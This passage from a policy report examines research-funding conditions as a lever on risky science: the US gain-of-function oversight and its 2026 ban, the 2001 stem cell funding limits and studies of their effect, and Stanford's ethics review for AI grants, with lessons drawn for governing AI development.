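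The departmental group could review only what an agency sent it, so an institute that wanted the results of an experiment decided whether anyone else would examine the risk. The health department also kept the members' names and qualifications secret, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The threats were a serious reason to withhold names, but GAO pointed out that the department could have described the members' expertise without identifying them. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and explain more about how it reviewed proposals. According to GAO, the department had done neither by December 2025.

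### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The departmental group never reviewed the most disputed project of the period. The NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, a grant for this project, which studied the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

NIH officials told GAO they did not refer the grant because nobody had shown that the bat viruses in question infected humans, so the viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. The officials also said they did not expect the planned experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people.

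The first reason points to a weakness in the definition. Scientists often study a new animal virus to find out whether it could infect humans, and the policy did not apply until somebody found out. There was some warning in this case, as GAO describes a 2013 study in which researchers isolated a horseshoe bat coronavirus that could infect human cells. But a virus that can infect cells in a dish is not necessarily able to spread between people, and a definition that covered every virus with the first ability would have included far more research.

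The NIH relied on ordinary grant supervision instead. After EcoHealth reported that researchers had built hybrid viruses resembling SARS, the NIH added a condition to the next year's award that work on such hybrids stop if they grew faster than the parent strain by more than a set amount. This was a sensible safeguard for viruses that nobody had good data on, but it depended on prompt reports from the researchers whose work it might halt. The NIH later found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners, and it ended their part of the grant.

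The health department's inspector general concluded in a January 2023 audit that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the research effectively. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late. The department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. EcoHealth depended heavily on federal money, so losing it was a severe penalty. But the suspension came more than four years after the late report had been due, too late to correct the failure of supervision.

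Scientists and investigators still disagree about whether Covid-19 reached people from an infected animal or through a laboratory accident. The audit does not settle that question, and its findings about supervision do not depend on the answer.

### The 2025 suspension

The government had planned to replace P3CO with a broader policy on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the new policy and to halt "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order's definition, as given in NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), covers research on any disease-causing agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts, and re-creating an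 extinct pathogen. Unlike the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus, the order does not list specific agents.

Two days later the NIH announced that it would accept no further applications for such work. In June it acted on existing projects. As the University of Maine told its researchers, the NIH would terminate support for projects by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in places without adequate oversight, and suspend all others that met the definition. These measures also covered collaborations that received no NIH money. Grant holders had until June 30, less than two weeks, to report any affected work the NIH had not already found, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

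Many researchers could not be sure whether the order applied to them. In the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, administrators warned researchers that the university had no clear guidance on how to show that a project fell outside the definition. They advised anyone in doubt to ask the funding agency, and anyone whose work met the definition to stop at once.

The list of suspended projects caused a separate dispute. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, the list had 40 entries, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. They also complained that officials had halted antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The officials have some case on tuberculosis, since the order covers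 experiments that make a microbe resistant to drugs, and a resistant strain that escaped would be hard to treat. That argument does not apply to research in which nobody alters a pathogen.

### The ban of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and the NIH announced it on July 28. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

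The policy forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for making mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Agencies may fund work that might lead to one of the outcomes, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, only after an independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not meet the definition of banned research.

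The drafters defined "potential" more carefully than their predecessors had defined "reasonably anticipated". Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the threshold that separates work that needs review from work that is forbidden. If experts gave an experiment a 5% chance of producing a more transmissible virus, most would call that chance non-trivial, but whether it is substantial remains a matter of judgement.

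Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the research falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution must analyse the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Proposals that an agency wants to fund then go to a single review body for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The body must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations.

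These provisions answer much of GAO's criticism of P3CO. They also end the funding institute's sole control over referrals, because the review body is to receive the scientists' written statements on borderline and foreign proposals and can audit those that report no danger. However, the body is not fully independent, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and the agencies still make the final decision on each grant.

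Most applicants will presumably state that their research is not dangerous. The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these statements each year. Scientists or institutions that break the rules, including by deliberately giving a false answer, can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

This deterrent depends heavily on the audit rate. Suppose the body audits 25% of statements and detects every false one it audits, and a laboratory caught lying loses five years of federal funding. The expected loss from lying is then one and a quarter years of funding, so lying would benefit the laboratory only if the hidden project were worth more than that to it. At an audit rate of 5%, the expected loss would fall to three months of funding. The policy sets a maximum audit rate but no minimum, so the body could lawfully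 audit no statements.

Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) points out that the policy makes compliance a condition of payment, which could also expose universities to claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money they recover. A colleague who knows about a breach would therefore have a reason to report it, even if the auditors never looked at the project.

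If an experiment unexpectedly starts to look like banned research, the researchers must stop it immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Even an honest failure to recognise and report such a result can bring the same five years of ineligibility. This rule protects the public from dangerous surprises, but it also gives scientists a reason to avoid whole subjects in which unexpected results are common.

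The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter rules since before the 2017 review began, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology objected in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and better training instead.

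Some virologists also support the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a campaign group, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the responsibility the policy places on lead scientists and its review of borderline cases, since no list could anticipate everything researchers might create.

How much society loses from a ban depends on what the research would have achieved, and experts disagree about that too. GAO interviewed eight of them for its 2026 report. Seven thought such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed it could pose safety or security risks. GAO chose these experts for their range of views, so their answers do not represent the field as a whole.

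### The position in December 2026

The policy cannot operate until agencies issue guidance, and it gives two different deadlines for doing so. One passage allows 120 days (until November 17, 2026) and another allows 180 days (until January 16, 2027). News reports in July gave mid-November as the starting date, in line with the first deadline. The review body was due within 90 days, by October 18. The government does not appear to have announced either the guidance or the review body by early December.

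Until both exist, the 2025 suspension remains in force, and 虎嗅网 reports that the 40 suspended projects are to stay on hold. The delay mainly affects borderline projects, because no body yet exists that could clear them. The most dangerous experiments cannot receive federal money under either regime.

Separately from the ban, the NIH is also preparing to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy for all biohazards, with fewer requirements for low-risk work. The public had until October 19 to comment.

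### Research beyond the funder's reach

The ban applies only to federal funding, so privately funded scientists may still do the research. The drafters write in a footnote that stopping all such work would require a new statute.

The policy has some effect on privately funded projects at universities that receive federal life sciences money. Such a university must check all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, against the definitions and report any dangerous work to its main federal funder every year. But the policy only encourages the university to stop such work. The recombinant DNA guidelines went further and bound privately funded projects too, as the case of Martin Cline showed.

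Institutions that receive no federal money do not even have to report. The policy encourages them to adopt equivalent safeguards and warns that not doing so may hurt their chances of getting federal funding later. That warning does not deter a company that never intends to apply, and the government might not know that the company's laboratory exists. In 2009, GAO recommended that a single federal body evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed. In 2023, GAO warned that unknown people in unknown places could be doing high-risk research.

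The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign organisation or country of concern. The 2014 pause did not cover computational work either. Scientists may write software that designs new pathogens and use it to produce designs, but the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. This limit is reasonable if the main danger is an accident, since a computer file cannot infect anyone, but less so if the danger is deliberate misuse, because somebody else could build what the file describes. The White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines biology and AI, but the policy gives the group no power to stop any of it.

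The Federal Select Agent Program is the health department's only programme that binds private laboratories. Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on its list must register, submit to inspections and have staff pass background checks. These rules apply regardless of funding, but they cover only listed agents, and officials can be slow to add new ones. In April 2021 an official at one research institution voluntarily told the CDC about a planned experiment that could make the Covid-19 virus more dangerous. That November the CDC added hybrids of the Covid-19 virus and the original SARS virus to the list. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported a hybrid of two strains of the Covid-19 virus, which the new entry did not cover.

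The CDC did not list the Covid-19 virus itself because hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to report every positive sample, and the agency could exempt them for at most 60 days. A rule strict enough to control risky experiments would have hampered the response to the pandemic.

### The cost of binding rules

The current select agent rules follow from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined whether these laws had harmed research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. It compared the number of papers published on each with the research funding recorded in two databases, leaving out papers to which the rules would not apply, such as review articles. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the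 laws did not regulate. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, gives the study's main figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The researchers concluded that research on these agents had become two to five times as expensive. The effect appears smaller than that, because research on the unregulated bacterium used as a control also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase gives a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

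Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Funding for bioterrorism research grew rapidly after September 2001, and a sudden increase can raise the cost per paper by itself, since new projects take years to yield publications. *Klebsiella* research is a poor guide to the size of that funding effect, because the bacterium was not a focus of bioterrorism fears. *Pathogen Security* adds that the study did not consider what kind of research scientists were doing, and Dias and colleagues recognised that their data were soft.

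Despite the higher costs, the yearly number of papers on the two agents rose markedly after the laws took effect, and the laws did not seem to deter new scientists from entering the field, according to Discover. The laws did restrict cooperation between countries, according to CMU Portugal, a university programme with links to the study. The figures do not include accidents or thefts, so they cannot show whether the extra spending improved safety.

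## The 2001 US limits on stem cell funding

Economists have measured the effect of an earlier US funding rule on human embryonic stem cell research by comparing the field with a similar one that the rule did not cover. Human embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about a week old and can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Removing them destroys the embryo. Researchers can then grow them into a line, a population that keeps dividing for months or years. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998. Congress had barred federal money for research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson used money from the company Geron.

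On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The donors had to have consented without payment, and the embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment. Federal money could not pay for making new lines or for using any line from an embryo destroyed after the announcement, but scientists could still do both with private, state or local money. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), "the life and death decision has already been made" for the existing lines, so research on them would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos.

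The rule allowed the first federal grants for this research, but scientists had expected more. In August 2000 the NIH had published guidelines for funding work on lines made without federal money and had invited proposals, which the new administration put on hold. The White House said there were more than 60 usable lines. The NIH eventually listed 78, but only 21 were available by early 2009, according to *Stem Cell Research: Federal Research Funding and Oversight*, a report for Congress. Scientists who also wanted to work on newer lines had to do so in a laboratory physically and organisationally separate from their federally funded one.

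Congress voted twice to lift the limit, and Bush vetoed both bills. His NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, told senators in 2007 that he could not see how research could keep its momentum with only the lines the agency was allowed to fund. Obama reversed the rule in March 2009. The older ban on funding the creation of new lines still stands. In January 2026, the NIH stopped adding lines to its approved list of 503 while it considers whether other methods could replace embryonic cells.

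### How economists estimated the effect

American research on these cells grew after 2001, but so did research everywhere else. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to estimate how much American research there would have been without the policy change.

Furman and colleagues started with a scientific review that the NIH published in June 2001, two months before the rule. It named 17 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, and a citation database covered 16 of them. The researchers counted the later papers that cited these 16, up to 2007, and sorted them by the corresponding author's country. They reasoned that anyone building on the early discoveries would have to cite at least one of the core papers, so the citations would trace the follow-on research.

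The comparison group was citations to 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes. American scientists had pioneered both this field and human embryonic stem cell research in 1998, and the two had spread abroad at a similar rate, but the rule did not affect RNA interference. Using research on adult or animal stem cells, a seemingly closer match, could have distorted the comparison, because scientists who could not get money for human embryonic cells might have switched to those fields. Few could switch to RNA interference, because its methods are so different.

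The calculation, called difference-in-differences, compares how American output changed relative to foreign output in the two fields. Suppose that before 2001 American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year in each field. Some years later, foreign scientists publish 300 on stem cells and Americans 150, or half as many. Part of that gap would have opened anyway, because other countries were investing more in science. In RNA interference, Americans now publish 400 papers and foreign scientists 500, so American output is 80% of foreign output. If stem cell research had followed the same pattern, Americans would have published 240 papers on it, so their actual output of 150 is 37.5% below the expected level.

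The real model also allowed for the year, the age of each core paper and the large differences in how many citations papers attract. It assumes that, without the policy, the American position would have changed in the same way in both fields.

### A sharp drop and a recovery

Furman and colleagues concluded that American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came early. Output was about 50% of the expected level in 2001 and 40% in 2003, then recovered to 67% in 2004 and 79% by 2007, when the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

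The rule can hardly explain the drop in 2001. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 came from projects that began before August. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election about whether the government would fund the research, and they accept that this uncertainty may partly explain the decline in later years too. The 35 to 40% figure is therefore better read as the effect of the whole funding dispute than of the final terms. The yearly figures are also rough because they rest on only 16 core papers. In the model, American output was about a third below the expected level in 1999, well before the rule, though that estimate is very uncertain.

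At the 25 leading American research universities, the average shortfall was about 33% and almost disappeared after 2003. At other American institutions, it averaged 46% and they recovered only in part. Interviews suggested that the rule did the most harm where researchers depended most on federal money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, but even it needed several years to find the money and build separate laboratories. Working with foreign partners was another way around the rule. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone had a larger drop.

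### Why a larger study found no overall loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found 1,847 articles on human embryonic stem cells among 79,939 stem cell articles published between 1980 and 2010. American scientists had contributed to 34% of these, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research. They concluded that the 2001 limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

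Both studies found that American research lagged at first and then caught up, and that scientists turned to foreign partners. Much of their disagreement comes from averaging over different periods. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even if American output had halved in those years, the share for the whole period would barely have changed. The larger study would therefore have detected a lasting loss but could easily have missed a short one.

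They also counted different things. By the end of 2001, at least 442 papers with American corresponding authors had cited the 16 core papers. That is ten times as many as Vakili and colleagues found from the whole world by late 2003, so most of the citing papers were probably about something else, such as animal cells. The citation study therefore covers much research that the rule never restricted. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010) counted only papers that reported experiments with human embryonic stem cells. American groups had produced 41% of the 989 published by the end of 2008, and Löser and colleagues saw no sign that the United States had fallen behind.

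The type of research matters too. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of papers on making new stem cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27% in 2006–2008. But the American share of papers on how stem cells turn into specialised cells kept rising. The early percentages for new lines rest on very few papers, since Americans contributed to two in the first period and five in the second, four of them with foreign co-authors.

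Moon and Cho blame the 2001 rule for this drop, but Congress had already barred federal money for making new lines. The rule could still have discouraged scientists from making them, because a new line was worth less if no federally funded laboratory could use it.

Other countries' laws seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding rule. Vakili and colleagues identified ten tightly restrictive countries, most of which banned research on human embryonic cells. From 1999 onwards, these countries produced 28% of the papers on other stem cells but 11% of those on human embryonic cells. The list includes Japan, which Furman and colleagues treat as permissive, as do Moon and Cho. Without Japan the figures are roughly 19% and 7%, so the gap remains. Laws may not explain the whole gap, because a country that bans such research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it.

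### California and the other funders

California was the largest new funder. In 2004 its voters approved $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research, to be distributed by a new state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. According to *Human embryonic stem cell research, justice, and the problem of unequal biological access*, the money could pay for research on lines made after August 2001 and for attempts to obtain stem cells from cloned embryos. Research funded by the agency was still subject to ethical rules, which Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007) describe in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* as strong, comprehensive and legally binding.

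But California's money came late. Lawsuits against the programme were still moving slowly through the courts when Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) published *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*. New Jersey became the first state to award research grants in December 2005, nearly two years after the American recovery had begun. Vakili and colleagues found that publications followed similar paths in states with and without funding programmes until about 2007, when they rose steeply in states that had started funding early and fell in states that had never funded the research. Private donors and foreign partners therefore explain the first part of the recovery better than state funding does. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the rule, though nobody has exact figures.

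In research that Georgia Tech described in 2010, Aaron Levine found that six states together had spent more on human embryonic stem cell research than the federal government in every year since 2007. Much of the work they supported could probably have qualified for federal grants under the 2001 rule, so their total spending exaggerates how much restricted research they funded. States could also be unreliable funders. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* notes that New Jersey reconsidered a planned $450 million programme.

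### From embryos to shared risks

Supporters of the 2001 rule objected to destroying embryos and did not want taxpayers' money to encourage it. The rule could keep public money from doing so even if every affected scientist found another sponsor. Vakili and colleagues call the American recovery a sign of scientific resilience, but if the research had endangered the public, the same recovery would have meant the restriction was failing.

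The cut-off date also depended on the moral objection. Supporters of the cut-off objected to destroying the embryo, which had already happened for the existing lines, and officials could list the lines that qualified. An AI model can do harm long after training, so a rule that exempted existing models would leave much of the danger in place. Developers also may not know before training which dangerous capabilities a new model will have, whereas stem cell researchers know which line they are using.

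Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funder's conditions most readily when the field is exciting, other money is available and the scientists disagree with the reason for the rule. All three were true of stem cell research, where most scientists rejected the reason for the 2001 limits and still resist such limits. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which represents nearly 5,000 people, has urged the NIH to keep investing in embryonic cells.

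AI is at least as exciting a field as stem cell research, and investors and customers fund the companies that train the most powerful models. A government research agency has less influence over these companies than the NIH had over Harvard. University AI researchers who depend on grants are more like the scientists at less wealthy American institutions, whose stem cell output fell the most and recovered the least. Grant conditions could restrain these AI researchers, but they do not train the largest models.

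People at the leading AI companies should be more willing to accept limits than stem cell scientists were, because many of them agree with the reason for the limits, which is the risk of catastrophic harm. But competition may still keep their companies from stopping, and the stem cell case shows that rivals notice when others hold back. Vakili and colleagues quote a researcher who heard from scientists in China, India and Brazil that American reluctance had given their countries a real chance in the field.

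A funding restriction might still delay research, even if other sponsors eventually replace the money. American stem cell output was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, partly because scientists needed time to raise funds and build separate laboratories. In November 2007, groups in Japan and Wisconsin announced that they had turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. There is no good evidence that the American rule brought this about, but a delay can give scientists time to find alternatives of this kind. AI companies that already have private money and their own computers would not face the same delay if a public funder withdrew.

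## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of AI grants

American universities routinely review research for risks to its participants, but seldom for risks to everyone else. An institutional review board (IRB) does this review, and if it rejects a study, no other university official may approve it. Its powers come from a federal regulation called the Common Rule. *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2018) requires the risks to a study's subjects to be reasonable in relation to its benefits, including the importance of the knowledge it may produce. But a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The board therefore weighs the possible benefits of new knowledge without weighing the harm that someone may later do with it.

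One argument for this exclusion is that a committee able to stop a study because of its likely political influence would have a dangerous amount of power. The regulation gives effects on public policy as its example of a long-range effect. Even the Stanford scheme's founders accept, in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, that concern about IRBs overreaching is reasonable, since almost any action might harm someone.

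Most AI research never comes before an IRB because projects that study algorithms usually have no human subjects, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to reduce the risks to living people outside a study. That might protect bystanders from an experiment, but it would not clearly cover people harmed years later by someone using a published method.

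### From statement to grant

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which gives grants to researchers at the university. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein, the political scientist Margaret Levi, the bioethicist David Magnus and the philosopher Debra Satz founded it. They had no authority over AI research, but they noticed that researchers depend on funding even when their work doesn't require approval from an institutional review board (IRB). Stanford HAI agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed a review of the risks to society.

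Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. For a small grant, the statement is usually about a page long. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The founders added this second part after early applicants named a risk and then simply argued that it was unlikely.

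Stanford HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel for ethics review. At least two panelists read each proposal, including at least one from outside the applicants' broad field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the score, which the panel's chairs use to choose the hardest cases for a meeting. After the meeting, some teams have nothing more to do. The others must reply in writing, sometimes more than once, until the panel is satisfied or concludes that there is no workable way forward. The panel then makes a recommendation to Stanford HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

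One large proposal in the first year was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software meant to keep students enrolled would focus on the students who were easiest to keep. The team promised to design the systems for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with varied groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these promises and approved the project.

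Researchers must take part in the review but need not agree with it. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), Levi said that the panel raises questions and the decisions "are ultimately up to the individual researcher". There is also little sign of enforcement after grants are paid. The founders planned to check on projects through annual grant reports. But Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025), lists findings, impact, future plans and publications as the required contents of a final report, and the list does not include the promises a team made to the panel.

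### What the first year changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to reply.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and researchers from 23 projects responded. The published charts show 26 answers, so some projects must have sent more than one. Fifteen of the 26 (58%) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is wide because there were so few answers.

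All 26 were willing to go through the review again, but about eight only if a funder required it. These researchers had already won their grants, and none had been asked to revise anything. They would probably have skipped a purely voluntary review, and researchers who had never tried it would have been even less likely to take part.

Stanford also publicised a higher figure, that the review had influenced 67% (four out of six) of the people the panel asked for a reply. Among everyone else it was 55% (11 out of 20), and the difference is far too small to show that a longer exchange with the panel had more effect.

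In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 of the projects, four could name something they had changed, including one who had changed the main research question. Six had barely started their projects but expected the review to shape them. The other six reported no change, although one said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, has publicly described how the review affected her team's project on buildings that sense and respond to the well-being of the people inside. The panel worried that employers would use the sensors to watch their staff, a possibility the team had not thought through. The team began to look at new ways to anonymize the data and expanded its research into what occupants would accept.

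For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel also named risks that the applicants had missed. Bernstein and colleagues found this by comparing the applicants' statements with the panel's comments, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. But 18 of those 26 projects passed without having to reply to the panel, so their teams could ignore the new risks.

Even when the panel insisted on a reply, it sometimes settled for little. One team wanted to develop noninvasive stress sensing for workplaces and recognised that oppressive employers and governments might misuse it. Its reply dealt mainly with protecting the data. When pressed about what would happen once the technology left the laboratory, the researchers promised to explain the importance of privacy in their papers. The panel recommended the grant, although such explanations are unlikely to deter employers who want to monitor staff.

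The scheme's founders ran this evaluation, though they brought in outsiders for the interviews. They had no comparison group and had not measured anyone's attitudes beforehand. Everyone they surveyed had just received a grant, and they report that a few researchers had applied to the programme because of the review. Several researchers described changes to their projects in enough detail to show that the review had an effect, but the evidence cannot show how many projects would have changed anyway or whether any of the changes made the public safer. A later study could compare these projects with similar ones at Stanford that had other sponsors, but the first-year evaluation appears to be the only one published so far.

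### The later record and a tool for predicting toxicity

By November 2024 the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was the most common risk, found in 80% of the projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%), the worsening of existing inequalities (60%), loss of privacy (45%) and errors by the AI (34%).

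These figures have no separate category for catastrophe, though some of the misuse could be catastrophic. The panel may have paid too little attention to extreme risks, but most of the projects probably did not pose any. A small grant to study a teaching aid is unlikely to produce a system that escapes human control. The scheme's record is therefore mostly evidence of how academics respond to criticism over fairness and privacy, where a better dataset or a change in design can often help.

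A proposal to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic was much harder to fix. Chemists want such a tool so they can discard dangerous compounds early, but it could equally help someone find the most poisonous ones. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) describes a 2022 paper in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and generated more than 40,000 in six hours.

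An example in the ESR's instructions helped the Stanford team spot the danger. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough for something so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the ESR for help.

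Magnus said that researchers who asked how to prevent misuse "had no idea of what to do", and the ESR had no ready answer either. He and others at Stanford wrote a framework for these researchers and published it in November 2024. It recommends restricting access to risky models, building safeguards into them and consulting other people throughout a project. It also suggests procedures for stopping work whose risks exceed its benefits.

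The review did well to make the team take a serious risk seriously, but identifying the risk did not remove it. Restricting access is probably the most useful of the recommended measures, but it conflicts with the academic habit of releasing code for others to check and build on. Stanford HAI presents the case as a success for the review without explaining what happened to the tool, so the case is poor evidence that the review can contain such a danger.

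### Whether the panel has refused anyone

In the first year, the panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. Stanford HAI says that when no feasible safeguard is good enough, the panel tells the team why the benefits do not outweigh the risks and informs the funder, but there is no public count of how often this has happened since the first year.

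Outsiders might also find it hard to tell when a project was refused on ethical grounds. In the 2025 call, the panel's recommendation is one of seven criteria for choosing among proposals, along with novelty and intellectual merit, so a risky project could lose to a safer one and look like an ordinary failed application. One engineer interviewed in the first year had feared this arrangement, with grants depending on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good.

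In the survey, 20 of the 26 researchers agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Some interviewees were warier. One medical researcher argued that it was unclear how much authority the ESR should have, because an IRB gets into trouble if it approves experiments that turn out to be harmful, whereas the ESR would face no such consequences.

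The founders deny that the scheme threatens academic freedom, because researchers it turns down can look for money elsewhere. That is a fair reply to the charge of censorship, but it also means that a dangerous project may simply go ahead with other funding. Losing the grant would not be severe for many teams, since a seed grant is worth at most $75,000. The review also takes little effort. One engineer described sitting down with colleagues for two hours to think of bad ways to use their technology, and nearly everyone interviewed said that a much heavier process would have put them off. Their cooperation is evidence that academics will accept a light review, but it is little guide to what they would do if a panel told them to give up a valuable project.

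### Conferences and other funders

AI conferences can reach researchers who never apply for a grant. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has required authors to discuss ethics in the papers they submit. Bernstein and colleagues think such rules are worthwhile but object that they take effect only at the end of a project, after researchers have chosen their data and methods. The Stanford researcher who had collected the data before hearing from the panel faced the same problem, as will nearly every author who submits a finished paper.

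Late review can still be useful when the danger comes from publication. A conference could ask authors to leave out a harmful detail or withhold a model. But it has no power over a company that keeps its results secret, and an author who dislikes its decision can put the paper online. When a lab trains a powerful model, much of the risk may also arise before there is a paper to review.

Large public funders have more leverage than a conference or a single institute. The European Union screened proposals for ethical problems under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and how two or more outside experts screened many of the proposals in line for funding. In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the National Science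 Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals. In 2024 the NSF was still asking for advice on how to do this, according to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics*.

Stanford's researchers replied that the NSF already makes applicants describe how their work could benefit society and could ask about harm as well. They suggested adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which would be cheaper than a separate process. The obvious difficulty is the number of proposals. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Magnus said that reviewing 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. The founders estimated that staff could clear about half of the proposals without involving faculty,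 but a national funder would still need a great many people who understand both the science and its dangers.

Private donors can impose such conditions too. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* credits Steve and Roberta Denning and Dalio Philanthropies with supporting the seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires the ethics and society review.

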